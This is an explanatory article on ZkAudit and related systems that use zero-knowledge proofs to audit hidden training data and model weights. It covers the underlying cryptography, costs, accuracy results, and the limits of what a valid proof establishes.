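# ZkAudit: auditing AI models with zero-knowledge proofs

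## Why audit a hidden model, and the cryptography that makes it possible

ZkAudit is a protocol for auditing a machine-learning model whose owner keeps the training data and the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) secret. Suppose a photographer wants to know whether a company trained an image model on her pictures. The company treats its data and weights as trade secrets, so she must either take its word or persuade it to give access to an outsider both sides trust.

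Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues proposed another approach in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2024). The owner publishes short cryptographic fingerprints of the data and the weights, proves that training on that data produced those weights, and then proves the answer to the photographer's question. She sees the answer and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), but not the data or the weights.

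The same conflict comes up outside copyright. Many companies offer language models only through an interface, Twitter published its recommendation algorithm without the weights, and medical data often cannot leave the institution that holds it. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues want an audit to reveal only the results for the properties both sides agreed to test.

### The existing ways to audit

The simplest way to audit a model is to rerun its training. The owner releases the data, the final weights and the random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training. Anyone can then repeat the training and check that it produces the same weights. This is convincing, but it reveals the data and weights the owner wanted to protect.

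In multi-party computation, each party keeps its input private by splitting it into random-looking shares. Several machines then compute on the shares without any of them seeing the original input. The more efficient versions assume that every participant follows the protocol, which an audit cannot assume. Other versions withstand cheating but require far more communication. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that training an 8-layer network this way could take up to 5 petabytes of communication, which would cost about $450,000 in cloud fees.

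That estimate is rough. It rests on Pentyala, Dowsley and De Cock (2021), *Privacy-Preserving Video Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks*, which used multi-party computation to run an already trained network, not to train one. The network had about 1.48 million parameters and recognised emotions in video clips three to five seconds long. With two parties, either of whom might cheat, one clip took 7,783 gigabytes of traffic per party and about two hours and twenty minutes. At that rate, five petabytes would cover about 640 clips. Training needs a great many passes through the network in both directions, so the estimate may well be too low.

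With three parties, of whom at most one cheats, the same task took 11 gigabytes per party, roughly 700 times less. But an audit would then again need a trusted third party. This party would never see the secrets, but each side would have to trust it not to collude with the other.

An appendix to the ZkAudit paper gives a firmer comparison. For one small image classifier, the bandwidth alone for a multi-party method that doesn't protect against cheating would cost $475,234, compared with $2,417 for ZkAudit's proofs. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that multi-party computation leaves no proof that an outsider can check later.

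The remaining option is an auditor whom both sides trust. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues think this is rarely practical, because the auditor would see trade secrets and need strong security and deep expertise in model training, and because the two sides often can't find anyone they both accept.

Confidentiality does not seem to rule out outside inspection. In September 2024 OpenAI agreed to let authors who were suing it inspect its training data, according to Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024). Futurism reported that the inspection would take place in a secure room at the company's San Francisco headquarters, on a computer with no network connection, under a non-disclosure agreement and with no copying allowed. A federal magistrate judge adopted the protocol, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024). Debevoise's *AI Discovery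 Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes a similar room for inspecting ChatGPT's source code in the New York Times case. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that companies routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential acquirers and penetration testers (people hired to attack a system and find its weaknesses).

But the authors had to sue first, and most rightsholders will not. Brundage and colleagues find that developers who admit outside assessors usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that these developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. They also judge that audits strong enough to rule out serious deception by the company are not yet feasible. So lawyers know how to handle confidentiality, at least when a court is involved. But a visitor to a secure room still can't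 tell whether the files on the machine are the ones the model learned from, and everyone outside has to take the visitor's word for what is there.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment is a short published value that fixes a piece of hidden data. It is binding if the owner cannot later produce different data that match the value, and hiding if the value reveals nothing about the data. A cryptographic hash, which turns a file of any size into a short string, is binding because nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. A hash alone is not hiding, because an outsider who guesses the file can hash the guess and compare. The usual remedy is to mix in a random value, called a salt, before hashing, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues salt the weights for this reason.

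A commitment shows nothing about its contents. To prove a claim about them without revealing them, the model's owner (the prover) uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier (an auditor, a user or the public) that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement has a public part *x*, such as the commitments and the claimed audit result, and a private part *w*, such as the data and weights. The prover shows that it knows a *w* that satisfies a fixed relation with *x*.

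ZkAudit uses zk-SNARKs, short for zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge. They have these properties:

- Completeness: a proof of a correct computation passes the check.
- Knowledge soundness: a prover with limited computing power cannot get a false statement accepted, except with negligible probability.
- Zero knowledge: the proof reveals nothing about *w* beyond what *x* already contains.
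- Succinctness: the proof stays short even when the computation is long. For one training step on one image, ZkAudit's proof takes about 9 kilobytes.
- Non-interaction: the prover publishes the proof once, and anyone can check it later without the prover's help.

Knowledge soundness guarantees that the prover had a suitable *w*. This is stricter than plain soundness, which guarantees only that such a *w* exists. Zcash's *halo2*, the documentation of the proving system that ZkAudit uses, makes this distinction.

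An audit needs proof that the owner knows a matching dataset, because a proof that one exists would be worthless. Hashes are short and the possible datasets are endless, so for almost any hash, some dataset matches it and yields whatever answer the owner would like, even though nobody could find it. The formal definition therefore requires every efficient prover to have an extractor, an efficient algorithm that observes how the prover makes its proof and recovers a valid *w*. The extractor may fail on an accepted proof only with negligible probability.

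A proof system is zero-knowledge if a simulator without access to *w* can produce transcripts that look just like real ones. This means the real transcripts carry no information about *w*.

### Turning a computation into something provable

To use a zk-SNARK, the prover first has to rewrite the program's computation as a grid of numbers and constraints that the numbers must satisfy. The numbers belong to a finite field, which here means the integers from 0 to *q* − 1 for some large prime *q*, with arithmetic that wraps around at *q*. Addition and multiplication work much as usual, but fractions, rounding and "greater than" have no direct equivalent and need workarounds.

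The grid allows three kinds of constraint. An equality constraint forces two cells to hold the same value. A polynomial constraint forces some polynomial in the cells of a row to equal zero. A lookup constraint forces a group of cells in a row to match an entry in a table fixed in advance.

Most of the work in a neural network consists of dot products, in which the computer multiplies inputs by weights pairwise and adds up the results. Take the inputs (2, 3, 1, 2) and the weights (4, 5, 6, 7). Their dot product is 8 + 15 + 6 + 14 = 43. If the grid is only six columns wide, a row has room for two inputs (*x*₁, *x*₂), two weights (*y*₁, *y*₂), a running total *b* and a result *z*. The calculation then takes two rows, in a layout that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues describe:

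| Row | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *y*₁ | *y*₂ | *b* | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 23 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 23 | 43 |

Every row must satisfy *z* − *b* − *x*₁*y*₁ − *x*₂*y*₂ = 0. In row 1, 23 − 0 − 8 − 15 = 0, and in row 2, 43 − 23 − 6 − 14 = 0. An equality constraint requires *b* in row 2 to equal *z* in row 1, since otherwise the prover could start the second row from any total. If the prover wrote 50 as the final result, row 2 would come to 7 and the proof would fail.

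After a dot product, a network usually applies a non-linear function, often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. ReLU is awkward to write as a polynomial, so the prover uses a table of permitted input-output pairs, such as (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), with *q* − 1 representing −1. The prover puts 43 and ReLU(43) = 43 side by side in a row, and the lookup constraint requires the pair (43, 43) to be in the table. The pair (43, 0) is not in the table, so the prover cannot use 0 as the output for 43.

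Because the table is finite, the lookup also checks that the input lies within the allowed range, as Zcash's *Lookup argument* mentions. But finer numerical precision needs a larger table, which makes proofs slower.

Once the grid is full, the proving system encodes the grid's columns as polynomials, commits to them, and shows that the constraints hold at a randomly chosen point. Two different polynomials of limited degree agree at only a few points of a very large field, so a grid that breaks a constraint will almost certainly fail the test. The random point comes from a hash of the commitments, so the verifier doesn't have to send one.

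The verifier therefore does very little work, while the prover has to fill in and commit to every cell. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues measured one training step of MobileNet v2, a compact image classifier, on a single image. Proving the step took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the precision, and checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, attribute the prover's burden to several compounding causes. AI chips do fast arithmetic on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, whereas field elements can be 256 bits wide. The prover must account for every intermediate value, and in training for every gradient, so it has to commit to and prove far more data than the model itself contains. When that data exceeds the chip's memory, the prover has to move it in and out. In one benchmark they cite, committing to and proving a single polynomial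 with 2²⁸ coefficients (about 268 million) took 463 seconds on a high-end server processor.

The grid's layout also affects how much computation a proof takes, which increases with the number of rows, columns and lookup tables and with the degree of the polynomials. The number of rows must be a power of two, so a computation that slightly exceeds one grid size needs a grid twice as tall.

### What "trustless" means

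The polynomial commitments can reintroduce some need for trust. ZkAudit's main version uses KZG commitments, named after Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg. They need a public list of values (*g*^τ, *g*^τ², *g*^τ³, …), where *g* is a fixed public element of a mathematical group and τ is a number that nobody may know. Anyone who learned τ could open a commitment to values it never contained. The commitments would then no longer be binding, and every proof system built on the list would be unsound, as Wang, Cohney and Bonneau explain in *SoK*. A model owner who knew τ could forge a proof of any audit result.

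Whoever generates the list generally can't prove to others that they have deleted the secret τ. In practice, many participants therefore generate the list together in a ceremony. Each contributes a secret factor and then deletes it. Because τ is the product of all the factors, nobody can ever recover it as long as at least one participant really deletes theirs.

ZkAudit can use the list from Perpetual Powers of Tau, a ceremony that began in 2019. The ceremony had more than 75 participants when Waiwitlikhit and colleagues wrote their paper, and 85 by January 2025 according to PSE's *Retrospective* (2025), an account by the Ethereum Foundation team that ran it. The same list works for every audit function, and anyone who doubts the earlier participants can add their own contribution before relying on the result.

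The alternative, a commitment scheme based on inner-product arguments (IPA), needs no secret and therefore no ceremony. Its proofs are larger, so Waiwitlikhit and colleagues focus on KZG, though ZkAudit works with either.

"Trustless" means that the photographer does not have to trust the company or any auditor. She still has to assume that the hash function resists collisions and that the zk-SNARK is sound. With KZG, she also has to assume that at least one participant in the ceremony was honest. Allen and colleagues write that zero-knowledge proofs rely on cryptographic hardness alone, whereas multi-party computation requires that the parties do not collude, and trusted execution environments (protected areas of a chip) require trust in the manufacturer. Their claim is slightly too strong for the KZG version, which also relies on an honest participant in the ceremony.

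Waiwitlikhit and colleagues call ZkAudit's guarantees "unconditional", but say in the same sentence that they depend on "standard cryptographic assumptions". Cryptographers normally use "unconditional" only for guarantees that hold even against unlimited computing power, and ZkAudit's do not. The paper's security analysis assumes a prover with limited computing power. It also treats the hash function as a random oracle, an idealised function whose outputs are truly random, and the authors acknowledge that real hash functions do not fully meet this ideal.

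## Proving that hidden weights came from hidden data

A company could train on the photographer's pictures and then commit to a different dataset that leaves them out. An audit of the committed data would miss them. So before any audit, the company has to prove that the committed weights came from training on the committed data. The part of the protocol called ZkAudit-T produces this proof.

Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent. The computer takes a small batch of examples and runs it through the network (the forward pass). It then works back through the layers to find out how each weight affected the error (the backward pass), and moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Training repeats this step many times. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues have the owner prove it one batch at a time:

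1. The owner commits to each training example separately, sorts the commitments and publishes the list.
2. Public randomness fixes the order in which training goes through the examples.
3. For each batch, the owner makes a zk-SNARK of the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update. Layers that stay frozen need only the forward pass.
4. The owner publishes these proofs, together with a commitment to the final weights.

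Training starts from random weights or from a public pre-trained model. Each proof must start with the weights the previous one ended with, or the owner could swap in a different model partway through.

The order of the examples matters because a trainer who can choose it freely may be able to change how the model behaves on particular inputs without anyone noticing. Sorting the commitments and taking the order from a public, timestamped source of random bits removes that choice. Without such a source, the owner can build a hash tree, hashing the committed data in pairs and then the results in pairs until one value, the root, is left to use as the random bits. This is somewhat weaker, since an owner could keep altering one example to get a new root until it liked the resulting order. A public source can prevent this because its random bits can appear after the owner has committed to the data.

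The verifier learns the model's architecture, because the architecture determines the constraints. Anyone can also count the commitments to learn how many training examples there were, and estimate from the number of proofs how long training lasted. The examples and the weights stay hidden, provided the owner salts the commitments to both.

### Gradient descent in whole numbers

Precision is harder to handle than the operations in the backward pass, many of which resemble those in the forward pass. The backward pass of a convolution, for example, is another convolution with different inputs, so the prover can reuse the same kind of constraints.

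A proof system works with whole numbers, so the prover multiplies each real number by a scale factor and rounds the result. With a scale factor of 2¹² = 4,096, 0.5 becomes 2,048, and the smallest difference the prover can represent is about 0.00024. That may be precise enough to run a finished network, but training multiplies each gradient by a learning rate that is typically small, such as 0.01. If a weight should change by 0.0001, a scale factor of 2¹² turns that change into 0.41, which rounds to zero, so the weight stays the same. A scale factor of 2¹⁵ turns the change into 3.3, which rounds to 3.

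Multiplication also creates a need for division. The product of two scaled numbers contains the scale factor twice, so the prover has to divide by it once. In 2022 Kang, Hashimoto, Stoica and Sun, four of the five people behind ZkAudit, had built a prover for the forward pass of realistic image models. It used 8-bit numbers and rounded every division down. To divide *a* by *c* in this way, the prover supplies a quotient *b* and a remainder *r* that satisfy

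*a* = *c*·*b* + *r*, with 0 ≤ *r* < *c*.

For ZkAudit, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues round to the nearest whole number instead, with the constraint

2*a* + *c* = 2*c*·*b* + *r*, with 0 ≤ *r* < 2*c*.

This works because rounding *a*/*c* to the nearest whole number is the same as adding one half and rounding down, and *a*/*c* + ½ equals (2*a* + *c*)/(2*c*). If *a* = 7 and *c* = 4, for example, the exact answer is 1.75. Here 2*a* + *c* = 18 = 8·2 + 2, so *b* = 2, whereas ordinary integer division gives 1. A prover who claimed *b* = 1 would need a remainder of 10, which is over the limit of 8.

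The paper's printed range check for the remainder, 2*c* − *r* ≥ 0, is slightly too loose because it also admits *r* = 2*c*, which would let a prover round an exact half down as well as up. The check also needs a lookup table with 2^(2*N*) entries if *b* and *c* are below 2^*N*.

To see how much the rounding matters, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues ran three existing versions of MobileNet on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with both kinds of division. They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's top five guesses. The smallest model scored 70.4% with rounded division and 59.1% with integer division, a loss of 11.3 points. The other two lost 10.6 and 9.6 points. The test used finished models, so it is indirect evidence about training. The researchers reason that a model that does worse on ImageNet will be a worse starting point for further training.

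The owner can choose the scale factor, but each doubling roughly doubles the time to prove a training step on a single example:

| Scale factor | MobileNet v2 (images) | Recommender system |
|---|---|---|
| 2¹¹ | – | 3.16 s |
| 2¹² | 47.5 s | 5.54 s |
| 2¹³ | 87.8 s | 10.49 s |
| 2¹⁴ | 167.0 s | 23.79 s |
| 2¹⁵ | 328.3 s | – |

Verification takes about 10 milliseconds for the image model and 6 for the recommender, whatever the scale factor.

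### The softmax

A classifier's last layer produces one score per class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. In standard classifier training, the gradient computation starts with the difference between these probabilities and the correct answer, so errors in the softmax spread through the whole backward pass.

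Waiwitlikhit and colleagues show the difficulty with two scores, *x* = [ln ½, 0]. The exponentials are ½ and 1, their sum is 1.5, and the probabilities should be ⅓ and ⅔. With a scale factor of 1,000, the exponentials become 500 and 1,000 and the sum becomes 1,500. There are three ways to go on:

- Dividing directly gives 500/1,500 and 1,000/1,500, which round to [0, 1]. In scaled units that means probabilities of 0 and 0.001, so almost all the information is gone.
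- Dividing the sum by the scale factor first turns 1,500 into 1.5, which rounds to 2. The result is [250, 500], or 0.25 and 0.5. Both values are a quarter too low.
- Multiplying the exponentials by the scale factor a second time gives 500,000/1,500 and 1,000,000/1,500, or about [333, 667], which is correct to three decimal places.

ZkAudit uses the third method. It also has to keep the exponentials from growing too large for the lookup table, because a score of 20 gives *e*²⁰, or about 485 million. The prover therefore subtracts the largest score from every score, which leaves the softmax unchanged and keeps every exponential between 0 and 1.

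Finding the largest score requires separate constraints. To prove that *c* is the larger of *a* and *b*, the prover shows that (*c* − *a*)(*c* − *b*) = 0, which means *c* equals one of them, and uses lookups to show that neither *c* − *a* nor *c* − *b* is negative. Repeating this along the list gives the largest score. When Waiwitlikhit and colleagues removed their softmax improvements, intermediate values left the permitted range and training failed.

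### Accuracy and cost

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested the method on three image datasets, comparing training in scaled whole numbers with ordinary 32-bit floating-point training:

| Dataset | Task | Training images | Accuracy, ZkAudit-T | Accuracy, full precision | Proving one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dermnet | 23 skin diseases | 15,557 | 38.5% | 39.0% | $1,824 |
| flowers-102 | 102 kinds of flower | 1,020 | 79.7% | 80.4% | $120 |
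| cars | 196 kinds of car | 8,144 | 49.8% | 50.4% | $955 |

The loss is at most 0.7 points. On a dataset of 900,188 film ratings, the recommender system matched full precision at a scale factor of 2¹³.

The last column is calculated from the slowest setting. For the flowers, 1,020 images at 328.3 seconds each take 93 hours, so one pass through the data costs about $120 on a cloud machine at $1.286 an hour. That rate is a spot price, which cloud companies charge for spare capacity. The prover can lower the total by packing more than one training step into the same grid, because the lookup table often requires the grid to have more rows than one step needs.

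ZkAudit estimates that an owner can prove a training run that comes within 1% of full-precision accuracy for as little as $282, which pays for about nine days on one such machine. Proving can take less time than that, because the owner knows all the intermediate weights once training has finished, so many machines can prove different steps at the same time. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues ran the training in full to measure accuracy, but estimated the cost of proving it from timed steps.

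The paper estimates that the next cheapest method would cost $26,637, or 94 times as much as ZkAudit. This price is hypothetical, since none of the earlier provers in the comparison could handle a softmax. It is based on an estimated lower bound for the arithmetic alone, which is 31,011 seconds per image for a prover called pvCNN, compared with 328 for ZkAudit. The real gap could be larger, but the earlier systems were designed for running networks, not training them.

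The image models were also fine-tuned, starting from weights someone had already trained on a larger dataset. The proof covers only the fine-tuning, so if the photographer's pictures were in the earlier dataset, they would not appear among the commitments. Proving the earlier training as well would be far more expensive. At about 12 cents an image, a single pass over ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million pictures would cost about $150,000, and training from scratch usually takes dozens of passes. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues expect folding, which merges many repetitions of the same computation before proving them, to cut costs at least tenfold, but they had not implemented it.

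### Whether a long chain of proofs is still secure

A long training run gives a dishonest owner many chances to cheat, and one forged proof anywhere in the chain is enough. Suppose each hash and each proof has λ bits of security, so that an attack on it succeeds with probability at most 2^−λ. For *D* examples and *T* training steps, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues count at most *D* + 4*T* hashes, commitments and proofs. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of them fails is no greater than the sum of the individual probabilities:

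(*D* + 4*T*) · 2^−λ = 2^−(λ − log₂(*D* + 4*T*)).

The whole run therefore loses log₂(*D* + 4*T*) bits of security. For a million steps that is about 22 bits, which leaves 106 of the 128 bits that *halo2* provides. An attack's chance of success is then 2^−106, which is still negligible.

The paper's formula instead divides λ by *D* + 4*T*, so the paper requires hashes and proofs with (*D* + 4*T*)λ bits of security. If this formula were right, a million steps would reduce 128 bits to almost nothing and ZkAudit would be insecure. The formula appears to be a mistake, because the appendix then subtracts "around 25 bits" for runs of millions of steps, which is what the correct formula gives for about seven million. The conclusion that *halo2* is strong enough still holds.

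Each proof is short, but longer training runs require more proofs, which increases the burden on the verifier. A million of the image model's proofs would take up about 9 gigabytes, and checking them one after another would take nearly three hours.

### Other proofs of training

Proofs of training were new when ZkAudit appeared. Garg and colleagues produced the first practical ones in 2023, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), but these covered only logistic regression, a simple statistical model. zkDL (2023) and Kaizen (2024) extended the idea to neural networks, though Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say neither implemented the softmax.

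Kaizen does have an advantage for the verifier, because it combines the proofs of successive steps into one short proof. In Liang and colleagues' comparison, that proof is 1.63 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to check. The prover needs about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million parameters.

Language models are hundreds of times larger, so researchers turned to a less demanding kind of training. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix *W* and trains only two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to *W*. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, that reduces the number of trained values from 16.8 million to 65,536. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a system now called VeriLoRA, proves the forward pass, the backward pass and the update for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters.

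Proving one training step on one example took between 122 and 249 seconds on a data-centre GPU. Computing the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds, and verification took less than 4 seconds. LoRA shrinks the update, but the prover still has to account for forward and backward passes through the whole model. Even without the commitments, 10,000 such steps would keep one GPU busy for two to four weeks.

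The VeriLoRA team puts the slowdown at about a thousand times the plain training step. Xia and colleagues, who share an author with that team, later found that proving took 5,000 times as long as the plain step for a 7-billion-parameter model with an input of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 11,100 times as long with 2,048 tokens. Opening the commitments to the frozen weights took about 11.5 seconds at every input length, while the time to open those to intermediate values rose from 6.2 to 54.6 seconds. When an owner trains on long documents, most of the proving time therefore goes to the documents' passage through the model.

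*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports faster proofs, at 16.8 seconds per step for rank 8 and 31.2 seconds for rank 16, with inputs of 2,048 tokens. Its design also combines all the steps into one proof of 4 to 6 megabytes, and ties each example to a record of its source and licence. But Xia and colleagues list the size of the model as not reported, so it is hard to tell how much of the speed comes from the method.

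### Proving a property of the finished model

Liang and colleagues' own system, zkLLMPoT, which came out in October 2026, leaves training out of the proof to avoid the computation needed to prove each step. The auditor first chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts text. The owner then commits to the finished weights. The auditor reveals the test passages only after this commitment, so the owner can't tune the model to them. Finally, the owner proves the score that the committed weights achieve on those passages.

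This takes a single forward evaluation, however long training lasted. Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion, with verification in under half a second. For the smaller models, committing to the weights takes another 138 to 206 seconds, but the owner can reuse the commitment in later audits. The proving times are sums of separate benchmarks of the main operations on synthetic numbers, so the time for a complete proof could differ.

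The saving comes at the cost of any link to the training data. The proof would be just as valid if the owner had trained on entirely different data, or had copied the weights from someone else. Liang and colleagues themselves warn against reading it as a guarantee of a model's provenance. (They also describe ZkAudit as requiring an auditor to see or rerun the training, which is wrong: the verifier needs only the published commitments and proofs.)

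Suppose a novelist wants to know whether a language model was trained on her book. With zkLLMPoT, an auditor could choose passages from the book and get a proof of how well the model predicts them. Unusually good predictions would suggest that the model had memorised the text, though the passages could have come from reviews or quotations. Poor predictions would not show that the book was absent from the training data. Akgül and colleagues cite work arguing that such tests can neither reliably confirm nor refute that a particular record was in the training data. With a proof of training, the novelist could ask whether the committed dataset contains her book.

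Many questions concern only what a model does, such as how accurate it is or whether it refuses certain requests. A proof about the finished model is enough to answer these, and it takes much less computation than proving where the weights came from.

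## Proving an audit result, and what the result leaves open

Once the company has published its proof of training, the photographer can ask her question. The part of the protocol that answers it is called ZkAudit-I:

1. The auditor sends an audit function F(data, weights), a program whose output is the answer the auditor wants.
2. The owner runs F on the hidden data and weights and makes a zk-SNARK of the run. Inside the proof the owner hashes the weights again, so the verifier can check that they match the commitment from ZkAudit-T.
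3. The owner publishes the output and the proof.

The photographer's F could compare every training image with hers and return "yes" if any comes close enough. In principle, F can be any computable function, including one that prints the training data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues accept that an owner may refuse such a request.

### Four audits and their prices

The censorship audit is for someone who suspects that a recommender system is holding an item back. The auditor wants the item's quantile, meaning the share of other items that the model ranks below it. The owner can estimate this from a random sample. For *n* independent samples, the Hoeffding bound limits the probability that the estimated share *p̂* misses the true share *p* by ε or more:

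P(|*p̂* − *p*| ≥ ε) ≤ 2*e*^(−2*n*ε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues ran this audit on the MovieLens film ratings, with 600 samples for an error of at most 5 percentage points and 14,979 for at most 1 point. These sizes fit δ = 0.1, for which the formula gives ln 20/0.005 ≈ 599.1 and ln 20/0.0002 ≈ 14,978.7 before rounding up. Making the error limit five times smaller takes 25 times as many samples, which raises the cost from $0.42 to $10.59. The actual errors were 1.1 and 0.1 points, well below the limits, because the bound is conservative.

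The 10% risk is statistical and adds to the negligible risk of a forged proof. That figure holds only if the owner does not choose the sample. An owner who could redraw the sample would keep redrawing until the result looked good, so the sample should be drawn using public randomness that becomes available only after the commitments are made.

MovieLens has only 3,706 films, so scoring all of them for one user would cost about $2.60 at the same rate and give the exact quantile of that user's ranking. Sampling makes more sense on a platform with millions of posts, because the sample size *n* does not depend on the number of items.

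A counterfactual audit tests how the recommendations would change if the inputs or settings had been different. The owner trains the model twice, proves both runs and compares the results. On MovieLens this cost $8,456, nearly all of it for the two training proofs, at about $4,200 each. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that this is 0.07% of the $13 million that an average S&P 500 company pays for a financial audit. But their recommender has only about a million parameters, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a large company would pay.

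For the copyright audit, the owner extracts features, which are numbers that summarise what an image shows, from each training image and proves that no image's features are too similar to those of the rightsholder's image. The demographic audit works out the demographic group of each item and publishes summary statistics. On the 1,020 images of flowers-102, each audit cost $108, or about 10 cents an image.

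| Audit | Data | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship, within 5 points | 600 samples | $0.42 |
| Censorship, within 1 point | 14,979 samples | $10.59 |
| Counterfactual | two full trainings | $8,456 |
| Copyright or demographic | 1,020 images | $108 |

The paper's introduction lists audit costs "as low as" $10 and $108, but these cover only the audit step. The first censorship audit of the recommender would cost about $4,200, because the owner has to prove the training before the result of the $10 audit is meaningful. Later audits can reuse that proof.

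The copyright audit also gets more expensive as the dataset grows. At 10 cents an image, checking a billion images would cost about $100 million. An owner who expected many requests could prove once that the features were computed correctly, commit to them, and then prove only the comparison for each new rightsholder.

### From a valid proof to a claim about the model

Suppose the photographer's answer is "no" and the proof passes. She now knows that the company holds data and weights that match its commitments, that training on the data produced the weights, and that F returned "no". To conclude that the company's model did not learn from her pictures, she also has to accept that:

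1. the committed data are authentic and complete;
2. F captures the property she cares about;
3. the result holds beyond the data used in the audit;
4. the constraints that encode F are correct;
5. the audited model is the one the company uses.

### Where the data came from

The proof of training shows that the weights came from training on the committed examples, but not where those examples came from. The proof would still pass if a hospital made up patient records, or if a company trained on pictures generated by another model that had learned from the photographer's work. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues name data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the training examples, as one of ZkAudit's major limitations.

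One remedy is to have someone else vouch for the data. For example, a laboratory can sign its test results, and F can check the signatures without revealing the results. In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) assume that the dataset is authenticated, and say that earlier work on proofs of training does the same. That assumption is reasonable for records whose issuer can sign them, but nobody signs the pictures that a company collects from the web.

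Completeness is a problem even for an honest company, because an audit of a fine-tuned model doesn't cover the data used to train the public weights the company started from. The photographer can at least test those weights herself, and their developer may have published a list of the training data.

### What the function measures

A similarity threshold is not a legal test of copying. Two photographers can independently take nearly identical pictures from the same viewpoint, while cropping or mirroring a copy may change its features enough to hide it. Whether a copy infringes also depends on facts outside the dataset, such as whether the company had a licence. The audit proves that no training image came within a certain distance of hers, and a court or negotiator would have to decide what follows from that.

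The demographic audit has a similar weakness. If F uses a classifier to assign people to groups, the proof shows that the classifier ran correctly, but it may still have put some people in the wrong groups.

Because F is public, both sides can argue about it before the owner runs it, and outsiders can criticise it afterwards. They can test it on known copies and non-copies to see how often it is wrong. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues describe their audits as proofs of concept that need to be combined with other work on transparency.

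### Results on new data

Whether a dataset contains a certain picture depends only on the committed data. Accuracy and fairness also depend on the examples the model is given, and users will give it examples that the audit didn't test. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a provider could certify a model as over 99% accurate on audit data even though it scored below 30% on fresh samples from the same distribution.

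The remedy is to use audit data that are independent of both the model and its training data. The Hoeffding bound then applies to accuracy as well, which no number of examples can achieve without independence. If a model gets 99% of 600 independent examples right, its true accuracy is at least 94%, with 90% confidence. With even 20 independent examples, the probability of a gap as large as 69 points is at most 2*e*^(−19), or about one in a hundred million.

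To keep the model independent of the test examples, the owner has to commit to the training data and the weights before anyone draws the examples, much as in zkLLMPoT. With ZkAudit, the owner could also prove that none of the test examples appear in the committed training data. The auditor would need new examples for the owner's next model, because the owner would have seen the old ones. Luck and colleagues offer a more general solution. They formally define security for this kind of certification and prove that their protocol template meets the definitions.

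*AudiFair* (Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026), a system for fairness audits, generates the test data as part of the protocol. It combines commitments and zero-knowledge proofs with coin tossing, a procedure that lets two parties produce random bits that neither controls. The owner therefore can't tailor the model to the test, and the audit can take place before the model has any real users. For 10,000 samples with 10 features each and a model of 100 small decision trees, proving took 42 seconds and verification took 2 seconds. By the Hoeffding bound, 10,000 samples are enough to estimate a rate to within about 1.2 percentage points. But the generated people have to resemble the real applicants, which is much easier to achieve with ten features than with photographs.

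Tan and colleagues do without test data. They start from sharpness, which measures how much the training loss (the model's error on its training data) can rise when the weights change slightly:

S(*w*) = max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of [L(*w* + ε) − L(*w*)].

Here L is the loss, *w* the weights, and ε now stands for a change in the weights of size at most ρ. Models in flat regions, where small weight changes hardly raise the loss, tend to do better on new data. But a single measurement can miss that a flat region is narrow and surrounded by steep slopes. Directional sharpness therefore makes a short series of small changes to the weights, each based on a random batch of data, and measures the sharpness after each one. The values stay steady if the flat region is wide, but the changes eventually push the model onto a slope if it is narrow.

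In Tan and colleagues' experiments, this measure flagged overfitted models and models with backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger) even when test accuracy and ordinary sharpness did not. A proof for VGG-11 took 88.87 minutes, while proving 150 passes of training step by step would take an estimated 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years. The measure is still only a proxy, and its theoretical analysis covers one class of departures from honest training, so a provider who trained specifically for a good score might get around it.

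### Errors in the constraints

A proof system enforces only the constraints that the programmer wrote. Even if *halo2* is sound, it can accept a wrong answer if the programmer left out a necessary constraint.

To divide 7 by 4 with rounding, for example, the prover supplies a quotient *b* and a remainder *r* that satisfy 18 = 8*b* + *r*. Without the limit on *r*, the prover could claim that the answer is 100 and set *r* to −782. The equation would still hold, and the verifier would not notice because the proof hides both numbers. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (2026) describes how the ezkl and zkml frameworks add range checks for this reason. Each check adds computation, so developers have a reason to remove any that seem redundant.

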